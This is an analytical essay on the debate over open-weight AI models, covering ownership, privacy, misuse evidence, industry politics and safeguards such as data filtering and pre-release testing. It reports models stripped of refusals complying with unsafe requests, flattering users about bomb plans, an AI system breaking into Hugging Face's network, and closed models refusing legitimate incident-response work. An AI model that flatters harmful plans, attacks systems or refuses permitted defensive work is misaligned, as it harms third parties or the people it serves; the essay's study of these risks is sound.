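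Scott Alexander develops Hartford's claim about ownership in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He calls open weights "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property". Companies let people use closed models temporarily and under corporate guidelines. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks, open weights could decide whether people live as free yeomen (farmers who own their land) or as corporate serfs.

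This argument is mainly about power, because a serf depends on his lord even if the lord is kind. Alexander is neutral about open weights overall, and accepts that there are other ways to avoid serfdom, though "fewer and harder". One might be a law limiting when an AI company can drop a customer, just as many countries limit when a landlord can evict a tenant. His argument supports a right to keep and alter a published copy, but not a duty to publish one.

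Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, is more concerned with surveillance. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident who needs help overnight to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people lack. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need.

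Gladstein's argument is about privacy and has little to do with values. A local model with all of OpenAI's refusals would serve his dissident, as long as it would discuss protests. It would also give Alexander a model he owns, but it wouldn't change the intellectual climate that Weidmann dislikes. An uncensored model on a company's servers would address Weidmann's concern but not the other two, because the company would keep the records and could close the account. Privacy and values overlap only when the best available local model refuses political requests, as a Chinese model might for a Chinese dissident. Running a model locally also doesn't protect a dissident if the police seize her laptop.

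### Knives, cars and chatbots

Hartford compared a model to a knife, a car and a lighter, and Weidmann told NPR that criminals use AI models because the models are "tools". The comparison supports two separate claims: that the owner decides what the tool does, and that the user is responsible for the result.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worries more about the encouragement some models without refusals give than about the information itself. These models have a "bubbly persona" and praise a plan to build a bomb as a great idea. He asked listeners to imagine such a model repeatedly encouraging someone with no other social connections. A chatbot can help form its user's intentions, which a knife can't do.

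This damages the claim about responsibility more than the claim about ownership. *Soft paternalism* allows others to intervene only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In Mill's example, a bystander may stop a man about to step onto a damaged bridge if there is no time to warn him, but must let him cross if he knows about the damage and still wants to. A model that warned once and then answered would meet this standard, and would leave the novelist free to write her scene. But if weeks of flattery from the model have shaped what a lonely user wants, a single warning from the same model is a poor test of whether the user's choice is voluntary.

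Hunter's evidence is anecdotal, and encouragement is a different trait from compliance. A model could answer every question drily, or refuse dangerous ones and still flatter its users about everything else. The cheerful manner Hunter noticed is probably left over from the original assistant training, after the refusals were removed. In principle, users could choose a model that argues with them. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals rather than having such goals imposed from above. The isolated person in Hunter's example may be the least likely to choose such a model.

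The autonomy argument does not cover minors. Mill excluded children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as placing the burden of proof, in their case, on whoever resists paternalism. A closed service can at least try to check users' ages and adjust its behaviour, whereas downloaded weights work the same way for anyone. Advocates can reply that parents are responsible for a home computer, as they are for kitchen knives. It also isn't clear that refusals protect children well. In a passage about the failures of popular services with safeguards, NPR notes that parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

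### Could closed models satisfy the argument?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The researchers turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its commercial models. But Anthropic decided how to use the results, and when a consultation produces a single model, the minority still gets the majority's choices.

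OpenAI went further in August 2025 by comparing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people around the world. It changed the document in several places but declined to adopt proposals to allow erotica for consenting adults and political content customised for particular audiences. OpenAI could defend the decision on political content as protecting other people, because customised messages can manipulate voters. But written erotica for an adult who has asked for it is close to the purest example of what Mill thought should be nobody else's business. OpenAI kept the decision for itself after hearing the case for user freedom, which is what advocates of open weights say a company will do.

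Users have a good deal of control even without access to the weights. By 2026 they could give closed models standing instructions, and developers could add files of background information and reusable "skills" that change how a model does a job. The software engineer Addy Osmani told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that almost nobody he works with alters weights, but they constantly rewrite the layers around the model. O'Reilly worries that those layers matter less with each release, as companies move more of a model's behaviour into weights that outsiders can't edit, making the model "an appliance you rent".

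Developers can also offer flexibility by vetting users. Anthropic relaxes some biological safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for life scientists it has checked, and in September 2026 it planned to do the same for security specialists. This is a sensible response to refusals that protect third parties, because the developer can check who is making a request instead of treating everyone as a suspect. It would help the biologists whose benign questions Opus 4.7 refused. However, Gladstein's dissident can't safely identify herself to anyone, and a novelist shouldn't have to be vetted.

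If a company offered every setting an adult could reasonably want, including erotica and grim fiction, advocates would answer that the company could still withdraw permission. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, notes as a warning about misuse that Anthropic can close accounts but nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model. For a user who depends on a model, that permanent access is also a guarantee that closed services lack. A contract could provide part of that guarantee by promising notice or a right of appeal, but it wouldn't have helped against the US government's order of June 2026. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* page dates the suspension of both models to 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. Fable's successor was on general release by September. Users of open-weight models were unaffected, although the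 best of those models were still a few months behind the closed ones.

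## Misuse and safety: harm to others and releases that cannot be undone

The main reply to the autonomy argument is that companies can no more take an open-weight model away from a fraudster than from a novelist. The harm principle allows society to stop people from hurting others, and premise 3 makes the same exception. Critics add that publishing a model's weights makes the exception hard to enforce.

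The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the owner of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control access and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

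Being unable to recall a model matters only if the model is harmful, but developers can misjudge that before release. If a closed model turns out to help attackers, its owner can restrict it, whereas attackers can keep using an open-weight model to do harm until defences catch up. How long that takes depends on the type of threat. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model is able to exploit, so it may become less useful to hackers over time. Instructions for making a dangerous biological virus would stay useful for much longer.

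### What people do with uncensored models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research group 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them suited to ordinary computers. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after uncensoring models became easier in late 2025.

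The researchers found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Of all the applications, 30% run on Hartford's Dolphin models, mainly because these are easy to install.

The researchers classed the other 1,232 applications as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless ones, so a novelist's writing tool would presumably count as ambiguous. Their malicious category may also be too broad, because it includes content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe legal erotica.

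These are counts of repositories, the folders in which people publish models and code, so they don't measure how many people use the models or are harmed by them. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, so many may have hardly any users. GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The search terms also targeted uncensored models, so they would have missed a church's model that had its own values but kept its refusals. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people misuse open-weight models in general.

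Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested whether models like these comply with unsafe requests. The study collected 8,608 repositories and tested a selection of the models with requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests, and modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Some models with 14 billion parameters (weights) complied as often as models five times larger, so a compliant model doesn't necessarily need expensive hardware. A small model that complies may still give a wrong answer. The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, but one person can download the same model many times.

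There is less evidence of actual harm. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another recommended software for removing refusals. Several people on X said they had made pornography with uncensored models. None of these accounts describes a completed attack. Misuse could still be common, because people who run a model at home leave no record with its developer. NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence. The relevant measure is how much harm open weights add, and none of this evidence provides it.

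### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's debut prompted Nvidia to organise an industry letter defending open weights. More than 230 organisations soon signed, including Google and OpenAI, which had initially held back.

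The signatories concede that modified versions of a published model are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI attackers already use. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not affect the people he worries about, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would be effective only if China took part. He also supports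 tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output.

Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but defending a population takes years even in the best case, as the American effort to produce Covid vaccines showed.

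In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Amodei of taking incompatible positions. If tests can catch dangerous capabilities, he argues, it doesn't matter how a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Mandatory testing could also become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. On biology, he writes that Amodei offers little evidence and that openness in software has historically led to faster repairs.

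Masnick's point about distillation is partly mistaken, because Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown is to stop authoritarian states from overtaking the United States, which is separate from his worry about misuse by individuals. The crackdown would still help Anthropic commercially. The concern about paperwork is reasonable, although Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Masnick's comparison with software is the weakest part of his criticism, because vaccinating a country takes far longer than distributing a repaired program. But Amodei hasn't shown that models can give attackers this much help, and he says testing should settle the question.

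In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If so, someone who supports only harmless open-weight models may end up supporting only outdated ones.

### Criminals, users and defenders

Advocates often say that criminals will get these models regardless of the law. That is true of models that are already public. For an unpublished model, this is true only if someone else soon publishes one as good. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Keeping a powerful model closed may therefore delay criminals by only a few months, which AISI regards as time for defenders to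 prepare. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that a ban would hinder criminals too. They would have to download a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. He compares this with gun laws, which he thinks improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. His reply is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and weaker for small ones. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had three to eight billion parameters, a size that runs on many laptops and is easy to pass from person to person.

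Hartford's answer that responsibility lies with the user leaves out others whose decisions also matter. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, supports open weights but argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would answer for training, testing and release. Companies that build products with a model would answer for the data and tools they connect to it, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. He notes that legal responsibility for harm on American roads isn't limited to carmakers and drivers, since in many states a bar can be held liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Punishment also deters users only if the police can find them, which is harder when they run a model privately.

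There is better evidence that defenders need access. In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside their network.

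Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's, and that the intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models, including one not yet released. So an open-weight model helped with the response to an attack by closed models. The case supports open weights more than uncensored models, since the staff apparently used GLM-5.2 as its developer had published it. Hugging Face adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on closed services. Vetted access to a closed model might have prevented the refusals, but it would have meant sending the data to another company.

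Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that equal access isn't enough. Defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it sooner, because attackers can do a lot of damage before everyone has repaired their systems. Attackers also used to be short of skilled people, and AI reduces their need for them. His argument is persuasive for finding flaws in advance, where even a four-month head start helps. But once an attack is under way, a defender may need any capable model that won't refuse the request.

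### Whether to wait for a warning

Alexander expects criminals to misuse open-weight models but doesn't want AI safety advocates to campaign for a ban yet. He thinks the public hates paying to prevent disasters and tends to overreact after one begins, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that give no early warning. In his view, hacking will give plenty of warning. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would respond by banning open weights long before the internet collapsed.

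He also expects warning signs before a major bioterrorist attack, because most bioterrorists are bad at what they do. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to prompt a ban.

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and thousandfold stages. Suppose attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and the two stages are a year apart. The chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is then exp(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent. If it doubled their rate, the chance would fall to exp(−1), or about 37%, which is still high for a policy that depends on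 a warning.

The problem is worse because releases can't be undone. A ban after the first attack could stop new releases, but it wouldn't remove the models already on people's computers. Waiting for a warning is safe only if it comes while every published model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### Leaving values adjustable and withholding dangerous knowledge

MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an uncensored Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked. One possible compromise would let people change a model's values and refusals but leave this kind of knowledge out of its training. Users can train a model to stop refusing, but that won't reveal how to make the virus if the model never learned it.

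O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), at the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. The milder filter used another model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

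The milder filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. On the harder of two tests, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the filtered subjects. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

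O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get, since the research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and weaker than leading models of similar size, and the tests used fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The results may not hold for a much larger model, which might infer missing facts from other facts it has learned.

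A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model would probably add little. They combined filtering with another safeguard to address this weakness, but no combination they tested withstood every attack.

Filtering training data appears to work for precise facts that occur in a small share of documents. It is much less reliable against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. This suits pluralists, because a community could still retrain a filtered model's tone, politics and refusals. But filtering doesn't prevent most ordinary misuse, since scam calls and harassment require no rare knowledge. Hacking would be especially hard to filter out because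 it relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

The compromise would also make the model less useful to legitimate users. Hartford's curious person might learn nothing about bombs from a model with a wider filter, and a biologist might get poor answers about viruses. Developers would choose what to remove, and users would struggle to reverse that choice. This still imposes less on users than letting a company decide what is indecent, because few communities need a model that can weaponise a virus in order to live by their values.

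### Tests before release and limits on hosting

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes another approach, with tiers of release in which risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open a model should be. It finds that developers have no commonly adopted standard for this decision.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The institutes published their results on 23 July, and Moonshot released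 the weights four days later, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

MacCarthy wants the law to bar models that fail safety assessments, whether open or closed. In August 2026 he complained that the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently left out open-weight models. Buytaert would block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought one was bound to appear.

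Buytaert's second condition could be impossible to meet if a developer in another country is about to publish an equally capable model. The least cautious country would then in effect decide for everyone. MacCarthy and Amodei hope to avoid this through cooperation with China. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would leave the market to Chinese models, and wants the US government to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet performance and safety standards.

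Wherever governments set the threshold, testers would have to judge a model without its refusals, since users can remove them. Only a model safe enough to publish uncensored would pass, and adding careful refusals would not change the result. Under this rule, the novelist and the church could alter any model that passed, but they might not have access to the most capable ones.

A threshold for catastrophic harm would not cover fraud or harassment, so hosting sites would have to deal with some of it. The International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, says sites can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. According to 10a Labs, deleting an original model does little because copies survive in other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so acting against them would have more effect, but it would also affect hobbyists and commercial services that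 rely on the same copies. Sites could act more narrowly by looking at what an application is for. For example, GitHub could remove the nine dedicated malware generators that 10a Labs found, while Hugging Face could keep the general-purpose models behind them, which people also use to write fiction.
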